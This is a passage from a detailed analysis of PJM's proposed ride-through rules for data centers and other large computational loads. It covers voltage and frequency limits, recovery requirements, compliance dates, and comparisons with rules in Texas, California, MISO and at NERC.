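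The schedule is less certain because NERC is replacing its process for writing standards, and the committee that authorized Project 2026-02 is due to be eliminated. On August 19, that committee stopped work on a group of low- and medium-priority projects so NERC could reconsider them under the new system. Meier warned that the change made it uncertain when the next computational load requests would start, although NERC's board and FERC wanted ride-through rules as soon as possible.

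The first phase took about eight months from project authorization to the FERC filing. If a ride-through project started in early 2027 and moved equally fast, NERC would file the standard late that year and FERC would probably rule on it in 2028. This schedule may be optimistic, because in the second phase NERC has to settle the technical disputes that it avoided in the first.

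## What PJM's proposed ride-through rules require

FERC questioned the lack of ride-through rules in PJM's tariff about five weeks before the July 2026 load transfer. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), a show-cause order dated June 18 and numbered EL26-67-000, preliminarily found that the tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable. It gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend their existing rules or explain how they would change them. White & Case notes that FERC sent such orders only to regional grid operators and left open what it would do in the rest of the country.

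Much of the order deals with how large loads obtain service and who pays for new lines. The reliability questions concern what a site must do after it connects. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff did not:

- require hourly demand forecasts, live measurements or communication channels
- provide for equipment that can detect changes in demand too fast for conventional monitoring
- let PJM disconnect a large load remotely when reliability requires it
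- limit a site's ramp rate, meaning how quickly its demand may rise or fall
- set ride-through requirements

PJM had to either propose these terms or explain why the tariff was reasonable without them. In September it told members that it aimed to file in November. It filed on November 16, the same day that other major grid operators filed their own proposals, as Howland reported.

PJM's ride-through proposal covers more sites than FERC's order did, because it would also apply to existing data centers and to those that share a connection with a power plant. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kV, and wanted "prospective reforms" that would not disrupt existing commercial arrangements. It left out loads that share a connection with a power plant, which it was handling in another case.

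Owners of existing sites could therefore argue that FERC did not ask for rules that cover them. But existing sites caused every load transfer so far, and rules for new sites alone would not apply to PJM's current 10 GW. Changing a UPS setting also need not disrupt a power or land contract, although replacing the UPS might.

### Where the limits would appear

PJM's November announcement gives the size threshold and compliance dates but no voltage or frequency limits. The limits below come from PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1. PJM scheduled another review of the wording for October 6, so the filed limits may differ.

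The draft's tariff language would define an LCL, require PJM to set minimum ride-through limits, and require each LCL to meet its transmission owner's version of those limits. The draft would put the limits in Manual 14B, which contains PJM's planning criteria. PJM can revise a manual through its own committees, without FERC's approval.

This arrangement would let PJM correct a limit quickly if a new event showed that it was too weak. It would also give data center owners less certainty, because PJM could tighten a limit without first justifying the change to FERC. FERC generally requires a tariff to contain the terms that significantly affect service and allows manuals to fill in details. In June it objected that PJM's tariff "does not specify" ride-through requirements, and a tariff that only points to a manual might not satisfy that objection. FERC could accept the limits and still tell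 PJM to move them into the tariff.

### Voltage limits

The draft table gives the minimum time a site must stay connected at each voltage. The last column adds the power the site must draw:

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum ride-through time | Power drawn from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None; site may trip | No requirement |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1.0 second | Same as before the disturbance |
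| 0.90 to 1.10 | Continuous | Same as before the disturbance |
| 0.80 to below 0.90 | 2.0 seconds | May fall in proportion to voltage |
| 0.50 to below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds | May fall in proportion to voltage |
| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds | May fall as far as necessary |

The lowest voltage band extends to zero, so a site would have to ride through a complete loss of voltage for a quarter of a second, or 15 cycles. That is more than 12 times as long as the 20 milliseconds in the ITIC curve. It would give relays and breakers time to clear an ordinary fault, with some margin for a slow breaker.

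When voltage falls below 0.50 per unit, the site may reduce its demand on the grid as much as it needs to, possibly to zero with UPS batteries powering the servers. It must then restore that demand quickly.

When voltage is between 0.50 and 0.90 per unit, the site may reduce its power only in proportion to the fall in voltage, so at 0.70 per unit it must keep drawing at least 70% of its earlier power. It may not switch entirely to its batteries. A UPS that switches fully to battery whenever voltage drops below 0.70 per unit would violate this rule during a sag to 0.65, even if it returned to the grid a second later.

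Many rectifiers may already have enough capacity to comply. If a load's power falls in proportion to voltage, its current stays the same, so the rectifier does not need to exceed its normal current. At 0.60 per unit voltage, a rectifier that can carry 125% of normal current could draw 75% of its normal power, and the rule would require only 60%. The difficulty is in the controls, which would have to keep the rectifier running when it reaches its limit and let the battery supply the remainder, instead of shutting the rectifier down and leaving the battery to supply everything.

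Above 1.10 per unit, the site must keep drawing full power for up to one second. Sites that left the grid in this range would push the voltage higher, which is how PJM explains the second loss of load in July. An operator can't switch off a capacitor bank by hand within one second, so if voltage stayed at 1.12 per unit, only automatic equipment could lower it before sites were free to leave.

PJM would normally measure voltage where the utility delivers power to the site. The draft refers to root-mean-square voltage, a standard average over the alternating-current cycle, but does not specify which of the three phases counts. If an unbalanced fault lowers one phase to 0.40 per unit and leaves the other two near normal, the site is in the lowest band based on its worst phase but in a higher band based on the average of the three. The site could therefore be allowed to move fully to batteries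 under one reading but not the other.

### Recovery within two seconds

After a voltage sag, the site must restore its demand to at least 90% of its level before the sag within two seconds of voltage returning to between 0.90 and 1.10 per unit. If voltage overshoots 1.10 after the fault clears, the two seconds start only when it falls back into that range.

Sites may need more changes to meet this requirement than to meet the time limits. A site with the typical UPS settings in planning models would take 14 to 25 seconds to recover fully, so it would fail PJM's test even if every server kept running. Its owner would have to shorten both the wait before the return to grid power and the gradual increase in current.

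PJM's proposed default returns the load before power plants have had much time to reduce their output. The draft allows a slower recovery only if studies show that the grid needs one. That might happen where many large sites share a weak part of the network, because thousands of megawatts returning at once could pull the voltage down again. The owner's convenience or the age of the UPS would not justify a slower recovery.

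### The limit on current

Drawing more current to keep power constant during a voltage sag helps a site's servers but can harm the grid, because the extra current lowers the voltage further for everyone nearby. PJM would therefore cap a site's current during a sag at 150% of the maximum it draws in normal operation. Current above the normal maximum could last no more than 0.5 seconds.

Under the cap, a site running at its maximum demand can draw full power until the voltage falls to about 0.67 per unit, since 1.5 × 0.67 is roughly 1. Below that voltage, the site has to reduce its power.

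The half-second limit matters most in the band from 0.80 to 0.90 per unit, where a site may have to stay connected for two seconds. At 0.85 per unit, full power requires about 118% of normal current. A site running at its 200 MW maximum could keep drawing full power for half a second, but would then have to return to normal current and reduce its demand to 170 MW until the voltage recovered.

The cap could prohibit a response that kept a site on the grid. The 200 MW site in the western United States stayed connected at 0.5 per unit by doubling its current for 0.4 seconds. If its earlier current was close to its normal maximum, that response would have broken PJM's rule. Below 0.50 per unit, the owner could comply by letting the batteries take part of the load.

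### The cooling exemption

The draft lets auxiliary, cooling and other mechanical equipment trip when voltage falls below 0.35 per unit, even briefly. Much of this equipment has no battery supply. PJM would subtract the power of the equipment that tripped before calculating the 90% recovery.

At voltages above 0.35 per unit, the proposed rules treat cooling like the rest of a site's load. A site whose chillers trip at 0.60 per unit could miss the recovery requirement because of its cooling alone, since large chillers usually take minutes to restart.

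### Two sags at a 200 MW site

Suppose a data center is drawing 200 MW, its normal maximum. Computing accounts for 150 MW and cooling for 50 MW. The draft would treat two different sags as follows:

| | 0.60 per unit for 0.08 seconds | 0.30 per unit for 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ride-through time | 0.5 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Lowest demand allowed during the sag | 120 MW | Zero, if necessary |
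| May cooling trip? | No | Yes |
| Level used to calculate recovery | 200 MW | 150 MW if all cooling trips |
| Minimum demand two seconds after voltage recovers | 180 MW | 135 MW |

During the 0.60 per unit sag, demand may fall in proportion to voltage, to 0.60 × 200 = 120 MW. If computing and cooling both fall by the same proportion, the grid supplies 90 MW to the computing equipment, the batteries supply the other 60 MW, and cooling drops to 30 MW for less than a tenth of a second. The site could also draw more than 120 MW, up to the current cap's limit of 1.5 × 0.60 × 200 = 180 MW.

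Once voltage recovers, the site has two seconds to return to 90% of 200 MW, which is 180 MW. The remaining 20 MW allows for a few pumps or server racks that do not restart. If all 50 MW of cooling stayed off, demand could reach only 150 MW and the site would fail the requirement.

In the 0.30 per unit sag, the UPS can take over all the computing and the cooling can trip. If 50 MW of cooling trips, PJM excludes it, and the site has to return to 90% of the remaining 150 MW, or 135 MW. The site could then draw 65 MW less than before the sag, a drop of almost a third, for longer than two seconds and still comply fully. If only 20 MW of cooling tripped, PJM would subtract only 20 MW, and the site would have to return to 90% of 180 MW, or 162 MW.

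The draft sets no deadline for cooling to resume. If the chillers failed to restart, the owner might have to shut down the computers several minutes later. The grid would then lose another 135 MW or more, even though the site had passed the two-second test.

If the same deep sag lasted 0.3 seconds, the site could disconnect because the sag would exceed the minimum ride-through time. The draft does not appear to set a time for the site to reconnect.

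### Frequency limits

The frequency limits cover a much wider range than any recorded load transfer has reached:

| Frequency | Minimum ride-through time | Power drawn from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Above 61.8 Hz | None; site may trip | No requirement |
| Above 61.2 Hz, up to 61.8 Hz | 299 seconds | Within 10% of the earlier level |
| 58.8 to 61.2 Hz | Continuous | Same as before the disturbance |
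| 57.0 to below 58.8 Hz | 299 seconds | Within 10% of the earlier level |
| Below 57.0 Hz | None; site may trip | No requirement |

The 299 seconds are cumulative over any 10-minute period. A site that spent 200 seconds at 61.5 Hz before frequency returned to normal would have to tolerate only another 99 seconds in that band if frequency soon rose again.

Frequency peaked at 60.235 Hz in West Texas in 2022, much higher than in July 2026 but still well inside the continuous range. The rough estimate of the frequency after a loss of all 10 GW of PJM's existing LCL is also well inside that range. The frequency rules would therefore do little in an event like the one in July. They would matter in a much larger emergency, such as if the Eastern Interconnection broke into pieces, when one area might have far too much or too little generation.

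For frequency disturbances, the draft says a site "shall" stay connected but uses "should" for the power it draws. In technical rules, "should" often indicates a recommendation. The voltage section uses "shall" for both. PJM may not have intended the difference, but an owner could use it to argue that the frequency rules only require a site to stay connected.

PJM makes an exception for under-frequency load shedding, in which relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers to stop the grid's frequency from falling. These programs typically start above 59 Hz, where the table would otherwise require an LCL to stay connected. A site in such a program may disconnect when the program requires it.

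### Event counters and other protective settings

The draft would prohibit a site from disconnecting or switching to backup generation "solely" because it has counted a certain number of voltage disturbances. The ban would cover both sags and swells (brief drops and rises in voltage) that the site would otherwise have to ride through.

An owner could keep a counter if equipment limitations required one, but the site would have to stay connected through at least six sags or swells in 90 seconds. The typical counter, set to three sags in one minute, would not comply.

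The number fits Dominion's practice. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a presentation to PJM's Planning Committee, reports that Dominion requires its customers to ride through at least six automatic reclosing attempts. Six sags occurred in about 82 seconds in July 2024, and Dominion's log for July 2026 implies six sags in 81 seconds, counting the original fault and five failed attempts to reclose the line.

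Both sequences reach PJM's limit without exceeding it. A site with a counter could disconnect at the seventh disturbance, which might be a lightning strike on another line or a voltage swell. If other sites disconnected after the third sag and local voltage jumped, a compliant counter might record the jump and reach its limit before the reclosing sequence ended.

An owner who met the recovery rule would have less reason to claim that the batteries needed a counter. If a site returned to grid power within two seconds each time, six short sags would use at most about 12 seconds of full battery output, instead of 40 to 60 seconds with typical UPS settings.

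The draft's wording leaves two points open to dispute. It does not say who decides whether an equipment limitation is real, and a control that considered both the number of sags and the remaining battery charge might not act "solely" on the count. Such a control would be more sensible than a simple counter, but an owner could set the charge threshold so high that the two worked the same way.

The draft would also require devices that trip or transfer the site for excessive current or voltage to use filtered measurements, a deliberate delay or both. For alternating-current overvoltage, the device would have to examine at least one full cycle, about 17 milliseconds. The site should not leave the grid because of a much shorter voltage spike, such as one a utility can cause by switching a capacitor bank.

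The proposed rules would also prohibit frequency protection from acting on a single instantaneous measurement. A relay usually calculates frequency from the timing of the voltage wave, which a fault can shift suddenly. The relay may then calculate a large change in frequency even though the generators' speed has barely changed.

### Stricter limits from transmission owners

Each transmission owner would have to set its own requirements for LCLs on its lines, at least as strict as PJM's limits, and every site would have to meet them. A transmission owner could set stricter requirements if it decided that the reliability of its system needed them, for reasons such as stability, protective relays, voltage or the time needed to restore service. It would have to treat similar sites alike.

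This lets Dominion respond to conditions in Loudoun County without imposing the same costs on an isolated site in rural Ohio. It also means a company with campuses in several PJM states could have to meet several sets of limits. A manufacturer that wanted one UPS design for the whole region would have to build to the strictest set.

Existing requirements vary among PJM utilities. Dominion's rule covers six reclosing attempts, while AEP requires large customers to ride through two consecutive voltage excursions outside its operating range of 0.92 to 1.05 per unit. AEP's real-time reliability staff must approve any exception. Egan and Choi's summary gives no required duration or recovery time for AEP. Under the draft, both utilities would have to meet PJM's minimum times and power levels but could keep any stricter existing requirements.

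A transmission owner could also revise its limits as conditions on its system changed. The draft does not exempt sites that met the earlier limits. A developer who bought equipment that barely met PJM's table might therefore have to modify it after more data centers opened nearby.

### Which date applies to which site

If FERC lets the rules take effect on January 16, 2027, as PJM asked, each site's compliance date will depend on how far along its development is by then.

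The September draft defines a new site as one that enters PJM's or the transmission owner's study process on or after the effective date. A new site would have to demonstrate compliance before it could connect and operate. A site would count as "transitional" if, before the effective date, it had begun a connection study, signed a connection or service agreement, started construction or opened. Transitional sites would have a year to demonstrate compliance, starting from the effective date or the start of commercial operation, whichever was later. The November announcement applies the same deadlines to "existing" LCLs without defining "existing".

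If the filing kept the draft's categories, the dates would work as in these examples:

| Site | Compliance date |
|---|---|
| Open since 2022 | January 16, 2028 |
| Under construction; opens September 1, 2027 | September 1, 2028 |
| Connection study began in December 2026; opens June 1, 2029 | June 1, 2030 |
| Connection study begins in March 2027; opens June 1, 2029 | Before connecting |

The last two sites would open on the same day, but one could run for a year without meeting the rules. That gives developers a reason to start a study before January 16. It could also delay compliance for many of the sites in PJM's forecast for 2030, because studies for a large project usually start years before it opens.

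PJM had reasons to accept that delay. In June, FERC asked for a reasonable implementation period and enough time to complete agreements that were nearly final. A developer who had already ordered UPS equipment might also need the extra year to change it. The case for delay is weaker for a project that has only requested a study and bought nothing.

PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centers start with much less load than they eventually use. The draft also does not explain whether each building on a campus that opens in stages has its own date of commercial operation. If the first building's date applied to the whole campus, later buildings might have to comply as soon as they opened, while separate dates could leave part of the campus outside the rules for years.

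An existing site would have to comply as part of any expansion to 50 MW or any other change that PJM and the transmission owner considered a "material modification". The draft does not define that term further.

PJM's proposal also does not explain how a new site should demonstrate compliance. An owner might submit a computer model, factory test results for the UPS or measurements from the finished site. These provide different levels of assurance, because a model may omit a control setting and a factory test of one UPS does not show how a whole site will behave. PJM would have to decide what evidence to accept before the first new sites connect.

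### The 90-day deadline for risky sites

The September draft also contained a much shorter deadline. PJM could have ordered an existing LCL to comply within 90 days, or sooner if reliability required it, after finding that the site was contributing to one of four problems:

- transient voltage instability, in which voltage fails to settle after a disturbance
- a cascading loss of load
- a risk of voltage collapse
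- another violation of reliability criteria

It is unclear whether PJM kept this provision, because its November announcement mentions only the one-year deadline. Even in September, PJM put the 90-day deadline in the manual but left it out of the proposed tariff language, noting that it was considering extensions. If the tariff gave existing sites a year and the manual let PJM demand compliance within 90 days, an owner could argue that the tariff should prevail.

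If PJM had this power from January 16, it could require data centers that had contributed to the July transfer to comply by mid-April, before the summer of 2027. Without it, PJM would have to rely on their cooperation until January 2028. An order would give owners 90 days, which may be enough time to disable a counter but not to replace hundreds of UPS units.

PJM has started to seek voluntary changes. According to PJM, its engineer Byoungkon Choi told members in September that staff would work with existing facilities on a plan to adjust their operating settings. David Souder called repeated load transfers "unsustainable" at the same meeting. Changing settings would be the quickest improvement and would help PJM learn which sites needed new equipment.

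### What PJM left for 2027

PJM's rules do not yet limit ramp rates, although FERC mentioned ramp rates in the same sentence as ride-through. Under Egan and Choi's schedule, PJM would develop ramp-rate limits in the first quarter of 2027.

Ride-through rules would not prevent an AI training center from cutting its demand by hundreds of megawatts when a computing job stops. They also do not appear to control how fast a site resumes drawing power after a voltage sag long enough that the rules allow it to disconnect. Ramp-rate limits could cover both cases.

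PJM would have to make those limits consistent with the recovery rule. A 500 MW site that had moved entirely to batteries during a deep sag would need to restore 450 MW within two seconds, an average of 225 MW per second. A limit meant to keep normal changes gradual would probably be far lower, so it would need an exception for recovery after a fault.

PJM also plans to develop an LCL "design envelope" in the second quarter and seek its members' endorsement in the third. Egan and Choi do not define the term. It probably means design limits for future sites, which could be stricter than the minimum for existing ones. A developer ordering equipment in early 2027 would know PJM's proposed minimum but might not know these later limits.

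The September draft does not address FERC's concerns about demand forecasts, live measurements or remote disconnection. NERC's CLO-002-1 would address data and communications, but someone at the site would still have to carry out an instruction to reduce demand. FERC had asked whether PJM should be able to disconnect the site remotely.

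## How PJM's limits compare with other ride-through rules

PJM's September draft closely follows a Texas rule, Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request 282 (NOGRR282), which the state's utility commission approved on July 9, 2026. Both have the 150% cap on current, the two-second recovery, the six-sag minimum for event counters and most of the same voltage limits. The approved text, in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), took effect on August 1.

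NERC's PRC-029-1 already sets ride-through rules for solar, wind and battery plants. California's grid operator and utilities broadly followed it in June when they drafted the data center limits in California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026). The table compares the minimum time a site or plant must stay connected at five voltages, along with the other main terms. The PRC-029-1 column covers solar and battery plants, and wind plants have a separate, less demanding curve.

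| | PJM draft | Texas | California draft | PRC-029-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 per unit | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.85 per unit | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| 0.60 per unit | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 0.40 per unit | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| 0.20 per unit | 0.25 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 s | 0.32 s |
| Post-fault recovery | 90% in 2 s | 90% in 2 s | 90% in 3 s | Available output in 1 s |
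| Frequencies a site must ride through | 57.0 to 61.8 Hz | 57.5 to 63.0 Hz | 57.0 to 61.8 Hz | 57.0 to 61.8 Hz |
| Cooling | May trip below 0.35 per unit | May trip below 0.35 per unit | No exemption | Does not apply |

All four rules require continuous operation from 58.8 to 61.2 Hz and 299 seconds of operation in the outer parts of the frequency band. PRC-029-1 is the strictest, or tied for strictest, for every voltage sag in the table. California's draft is the strictest for high voltage, and the Texas rule is the strictest for high frequency. Among the three rules for data centers, PJM's is the strictest for very deep sags.

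### Where PJM and Texas differ

If voltage sagged to 0.20 per unit for 0.2 seconds, a site in Texas could disconnect after 0.15 seconds, while one in PJM would have to stay connected. Ordinary faults clear much faster than that, as the Virginia faults of 2024 and 2026 did, so PJM's extra tenth of a second matters mainly when a breaker fails to open and backup equipment has to isolate the fault. Some of these faults last longer than even PJM's limit, as the longest West Texas fault of December 2022 did.

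Sags between 0.50 and 0.80 per unit are more common than very deep ones, and the rules differ more in that range than the table suggests. PJM would require a site to keep drawing power in proportion to the voltage. For sites that complete their connection agreements after November 14, 2025, and by January 1, 2028, Texas requires this only "if capable." A UPS that moves its whole load to batteries at 0.65 per unit would violate PJM's draft, but it could comply in Texas if it was not capable of more and returned to 90% within two seconds.

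Texas sites that complete their agreements after January 1, 2028, lose that allowance. They may still switch to batteries when voltage falls below 0.80 per unit, if they begin returning to grid power within a quarter of a second of voltage recovering and reach 90% within half a second. PJM's draft has no such option. For the grid, a UPS that returns this quickly may be nearly as good as one that never switches to batteries, so PJM could add the option with little loss to the grid.

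Texas is also more lenient about sustained high voltage. Until January 1, 2028, a site may disconnect if voltage stays above 1.08 per unit for at least five seconds and its equipment needs the protection. PJM would require continuous operation up to 1.10 per unit. The Texas exception would be risky in northern Virginia, given the high voltage that followed the first loss of load in July 2026.

The Texas frequency limits suit a smaller network, where frequency moves further. Sites that disconnected at 61.8 Hz would add to the surplus of power that had raised the frequency. A company that used its PJM settings in Texas would therefore have to widen its high-frequency setting, while a Texas site moving to PJM would have to tolerate frequencies half a hertz lower.

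Two other Texas provisions have no equivalent in PJM's draft. The first requires owners to set protective equipment to ride through disturbances beyond the minimum, as far as the equipment allows. If a UPS can tolerate a deep sag for 0.4 seconds, the owner may not set it to disconnect at 0.25 seconds. The second is a procedure for sites that fail to meet the requirements. The owner has 90 days to find and report the cause, another 90 to submit a plan to fix it, and normally 180 more to carry out the plan. If continued operation poses an imminent risk, ERCOT can order the site to disconnect until it shows that it can comply.

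The PJM and Texas cooling exemptions start at the same voltage, but the amount of load they exempt may differ. PJM would subtract only the cooling equipment that tripped before calculating the 90% recovery. The Texas text subtracts "the amount of pre-disturbance cooling load" if any cooling trips, which could mean all the site's cooling load, including equipment that stayed on. At a 200 MW site with 50 MW of cooling, of which 20 MW tripped, PJM would require a return to 162 MW, while Texas might require only 135 MW.

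The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, wanted a much broader exemption. According to ERCOT, it asked that the voltage limits cover only the computing equipment or 70% of a site's total load. That would have let cooling trip during moderate sags too.

### Power plants and the California draft

PRC-029-1 requires much longer ride-through than PJM's draft, especially in moderate sags. If voltage stayed at 0.60 per unit for one second, a solar plant would have to remain connected, but a data center in PJM could disconnect after half a second. The difference makes some sense because, when voltage stays low after a fault, losing a power plant usually makes the problem worse, while losing some load can help voltage recover. But if too much load disconnects, voltage can rise too far.

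California ISO and the utilities chose a six-second limit for voltage sags between 0.70 and 0.90 per unit. Their simulations showed that after some three-phase faults, voltage in parts of California could take six seconds or longer to return above 0.90. Under a two-second limit like PJM's, data centers there could disconnect after the fault had cleared but before the grid had recovered.

California's limit for high voltage also came from local studies. Normal voltage on its grid can approach 1.10 per unit, and the simulations showed voltage staying above that level for more than a second after major disturbances. The draft therefore requires two seconds of ride-through, twice as long as PRC-029-1 requires.

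Some of California's wording would settle points that PJM's draft leaves open. California would measure a sag on whichever phase has the lowest voltage, so an owner could not average the three. It would also add up the time at low voltage within any 10-second period. After recovering, a site may not make "sustained or repeated" reductions in demand. This would apply to a data center that passes the recovery test and then shuts down its servers because the chillers never restarted.

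But the California draft doesn't yet define how far a site may reduce its power during a sag or how much extra current it may draw, the points on which PJM's proposal is most specific. Until it does, a site could meet the long ride-through times while its batteries carried most of the load.

### MISO's draft and the NERC working group's request

MISO's draft would require a faster recovery than PJM's or the Texas rule. According to Egan and Choi, a site would have to return to 90% of its earlier demand within one second of voltage rising above 0.90 per unit. A UPS that took 1.5 seconds to return would pass in Virginia and Texas but fail in MISO's part of Illinois. Like PJM, MISO would allow a slower recovery if studies showed that the grid needed one.

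ERCOT proposed the same one-second limit in 2025, as *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* reports, but its final rule allows two seconds. A UPS with typical settings would fail either limit, so most owners would have to change their controls. The extra second mainly helps owners whose rectifiers can't increase their current within one second.

MISO's draft treats voltage sags much as PJM's does. In one range of voltages, a site may reduce its power only in proportion to the sag, and at lower voltages it may reduce power as far as necessary to stay connected. MISO's frequency band matches the one in PRC-029-1 and therefore PJM's. MISO would prohibit any reduction in power in the continuous part of that band, while PJM's draft says only that sites "should" maintain their power.

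According to Texas RE, *Large Load Disturbance Performance*, a draft white paper by NERC's Large Load Working Group, recommends using Texas's NOGRR282 as the baseline for future NERC-wide requirements. The recommendation allows local changes where an analysis of the particular grid supports them. Meier says the national voltage limits would be a modified version of the Texas ones, while frequency limits would vary by network.

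The group's separate request for a ride-through standard also includes a voltage envelope. Egan and Choi's chart of the envelope marks 0.25 seconds and a voltage of 1.15 per unit. This suggests that the group prefers PJM's 0.25 seconds to the shorter Texas time for the deepest sags, and that it would treat voltages above 1.15 differently from those just above 1.10. The request lets the standard's drafters decide how to treat cooling.

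If NERC adopted voltage limits close to these, most sites that met PJM's rules would need few changes to meet them. The main uncertainty is high voltage. Requiring sites to ride through voltages between 1.10 and 1.15 per unit for longer than PJM's one second could affect UPS units that owners had just adjusted for PJM's limit.

### The older Dominion and AEP requirements

Dominion and AEP specify how many disturbances their customers must survive. Dominion's customers must survive at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, and AEP's must survive two consecutive excursions outside 0.92 to 1.05 per unit. Specifying a number addresses event counters, which an envelope alone can miss. Texas and PJM address them by adding the six-sag rule to their envelopes.

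Dominion's count-based rule also leaves gaps. It covers the sags Dominion's equipment normally produces, so it sets no clear limit for a fault that takes 0.2 seconds to clear. *Best Practices* also reports that Dominion recommends setting undervoltage protection to act at 0.85 per unit or lower, with short delays to avoid needless transfers. A UPS set to transfer its load off the grid after 0.1 seconds at 0.84 per unit could ride through all six reclosing attempts but would fail PJM's two-second limit at that voltage.

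AEP's rule doesn't specify the depth or duration of the voltage deviations a site must ride through. Read literally, it would require a site to survive two complete losses of voltage of any length, which AEP almost certainly did not intend. It also counts small deviations that PJM treats as normal operation, such as voltages of 0.91 or 1.06 per unit. A site that disconnected on the third sag of a reclosing sequence would satisfy AEP's rule but not PJM's.

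Neither utility sets a numerical recovery time, according to *Best Practices*. Customers propose their own plans for returning to the grid, and AEP coordinates their return so the load does not cause another voltage sag. PJM's default of 90% recovery within two seconds would replace much of this staged return after a short fault. AEP could keep a slower return only where studies showed it was necessary.

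### Existing sites

PJM would give existing data centers a year to comply. Texas exempts those that were operating, or had ERCOT's written approval to connect to live power, by November 14, 2025, the date on ERCOT's original impact analysis for the rule.

For a site that had only signed its agreements by then to qualify, the transmission company must also have received notice to start building the connection and the necessary money or financial security. In most cases, ERCOT must also have approved the site's connection study. Some sites outside that study process could qualify with ERCOT's written approval if they connected by the end of 2026. Any exempt site loses its exemption if it makes a change large enough to fall under ERCOT's study process for large loads.

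Developers contested the date. The Data Center Coalition first proposed January 1, 2027, then June 30, 2026. Vistra, a power company, asked for July 10, 2026, the day after the commission eventually approved the rule. Vistra and others also argued that the November date made the rule impermissibly retroactive. ERCOT disagreed.

One clear advantage of a cutoff date in the past is that developers can't rush to meet it. PJM's draft gives developers a reason to start a connection study early, but in Texas a developer who learned of the rule in the spring of 2026 could do nothing to qualify. The disadvantage was that some companies had signed contracts or ordered equipment between November and July without knowing the final limits.

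The main argument for exempting existing sites is cost. Data center supporters told Texas regulators that redesigning their facilities would cost billions of dollars and take years, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. Owners chose their equipment before such rules existed, and some of it may need to be replaced rather than reconfigured. In comments to ERCOT, the Data Center Coalition opposed rapid implementation and asked for an engineering process first.

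According to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026), exempt facilities that can't meet the limits may still have to reduce their consumption at times. An owner could compare the cost of new equipment with the income lost during those hours. For a cryptocurrency mine that already cuts back when power is expensive, cutting back for a few more hours may cost less than buying a UPS. A data center that rents space to other firms has much less freedom to reduce its load.

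PJM has a stronger reason than Texas to include existing sites, because a Texas-style exemption would probably have covered most of the sites that left the grid on July 22. In Texas, ERCOT identified the largest possible losses in a review of customers still seeking to connect. The Texas exemption still leaves a gap, because existing cryptocurrency mines caused most of the recorded events there.

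ESIG notes that applying requirements to wind and solar plants after they were built proved costly and technically difficult. That experience supports writing rules for new sites early, but it doesn't show what to do about sites that are already causing trouble. PJM's one-year deadline applies to both simple settings changes and major equipment replacements. PJM could require the settings changes first and allow more time for new equipment. The tiers in the NERC working group's request would allow this approach. California has not yet decided whether existing customers must comply.

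### One continental rule or several regional ones

In New York, large loads are expected to stay connected through "reasonable" disturbances, but nobody has formally defined the term. NYSRC's *Reliability Risks for Large Loads* (2026), from the state's reliability council, warns that without a defined requirement, large loads respond to disturbances in widely different ways. A grid operator then can't predict how much load will disconnect during a fault, which is one reason for a common rule.

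Different rules also raise costs for companies that build the same data center in several regions. At a voltage of 0.50 per unit, PJM would require half a second of ride-through, while *Best Practices* reports that SPP, the grid operator for much of the central Plains, used a curve with about 0.15 seconds. Meeting MISO's faster recovery time could require another change to the UPS controls. A common rule would give manufacturers one target for design and testing. It would also stop developers from choosing a location for its weaker rules, which matters because a load transfer there could change the frequency across the Eastern Interconnection.

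A two-second limit at 0.85 per unit may work well in Virginia, where voltage recovers almost as soon as a fault clears, but California's studies found places where it would be too short. According to California ISO, Alberta's grid operator sets a default recovery time of one second but can extend it to 10 seconds where the local grid is weak. ESIG's *Large Load Interconnection Performance Requirements* likewise offers guidance for operators to tailor to their own jurisdictions.

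Regional operators can also act sooner. The Texas rule took about eight months from proposal to approval, and PJM filed less than four months after the July event. A continental standard takes longer to write and may need correction later. A revised version of the solar and wind standard, PRC-029-2, passed its final ballot on August 7 (Henry, 2026, *August 2026 NERC Update*). Three days later, NERC posted guidance on using discretion in enforcing the existing version.

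The white paper recommends a national minimum with stricter local limits, which would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. Manufacturers could design for the minimum, and California could still require six seconds where its studies justify it. How well this works depends on how much evidence a region needs before it can set stricter limits. The white paper calls for system-specific analysis, but PJM would let a transmission owner impose stricter limits without expressly requiring a study. That could leave data center companies with nearly as many different rules as they have now.

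## Whether the rules would prevent another large load transfer

In its November announcement, PJM claimed that its limits "would have mitigated the impacts to the grid" on July 22 if they had been in force and data centers had followed them. For that to be true, the voltage sags had to fall inside the ride-through envelope, and the rules had to cover the sites that left the grid. Those sites also needed equipment that could comply and was set to do so. The public record supports the claim on the sags but contains much less evidence about the sites.

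### The July event under PJM's limits

Dominion's equipment cleared the original fault and every failed reclosing attempt within 50 milliseconds. PJM's September draft would require a site to ride through a complete loss of voltage for 250 milliseconds, so it would have covered every sag, regardless of depth. The six sags in 81 seconds were also within the draft's minimum for event counters, but one more would have exceeded it.

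The depth of the sags still matters because it determines how much power a site may stop drawing and whether its cooling may trip. The presentation by Wharton and Dominion does not give how deep the sags were at the data centers, but the type of fault allows an estimate. In a solid short circuit between two phases, the voltage from each of those phases to ground falls to about 0.5 per unit at the fault, and the voltage between them falls to zero. The sags are shallower farther from the fault.

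The draft does not make clear whether PJM would measure voltage from each phase to ground or between phases. If it measured from phase to ground, the sites would have had to keep drawing at least about half their power and keep their cooling running. If it measured between phases, sites close to the fault could have switched entirely to batteries and let their cooling trip.

Even full compliance would have allowed some load to stay off the grid. The table applies the draft's recovery rule to the 3,869 MW fall in Dominion's area:

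| Assumption | Largest lasting loss allowed |
|---|---|
| No cooling qualifies for the exemption | About 390 MW |
| Cooling is a quarter of the load, and all of it trips | About 1,260 MW |
| Cooling and other auxiliary load is a third of the total, and all of it trips | About 1,550 MW |

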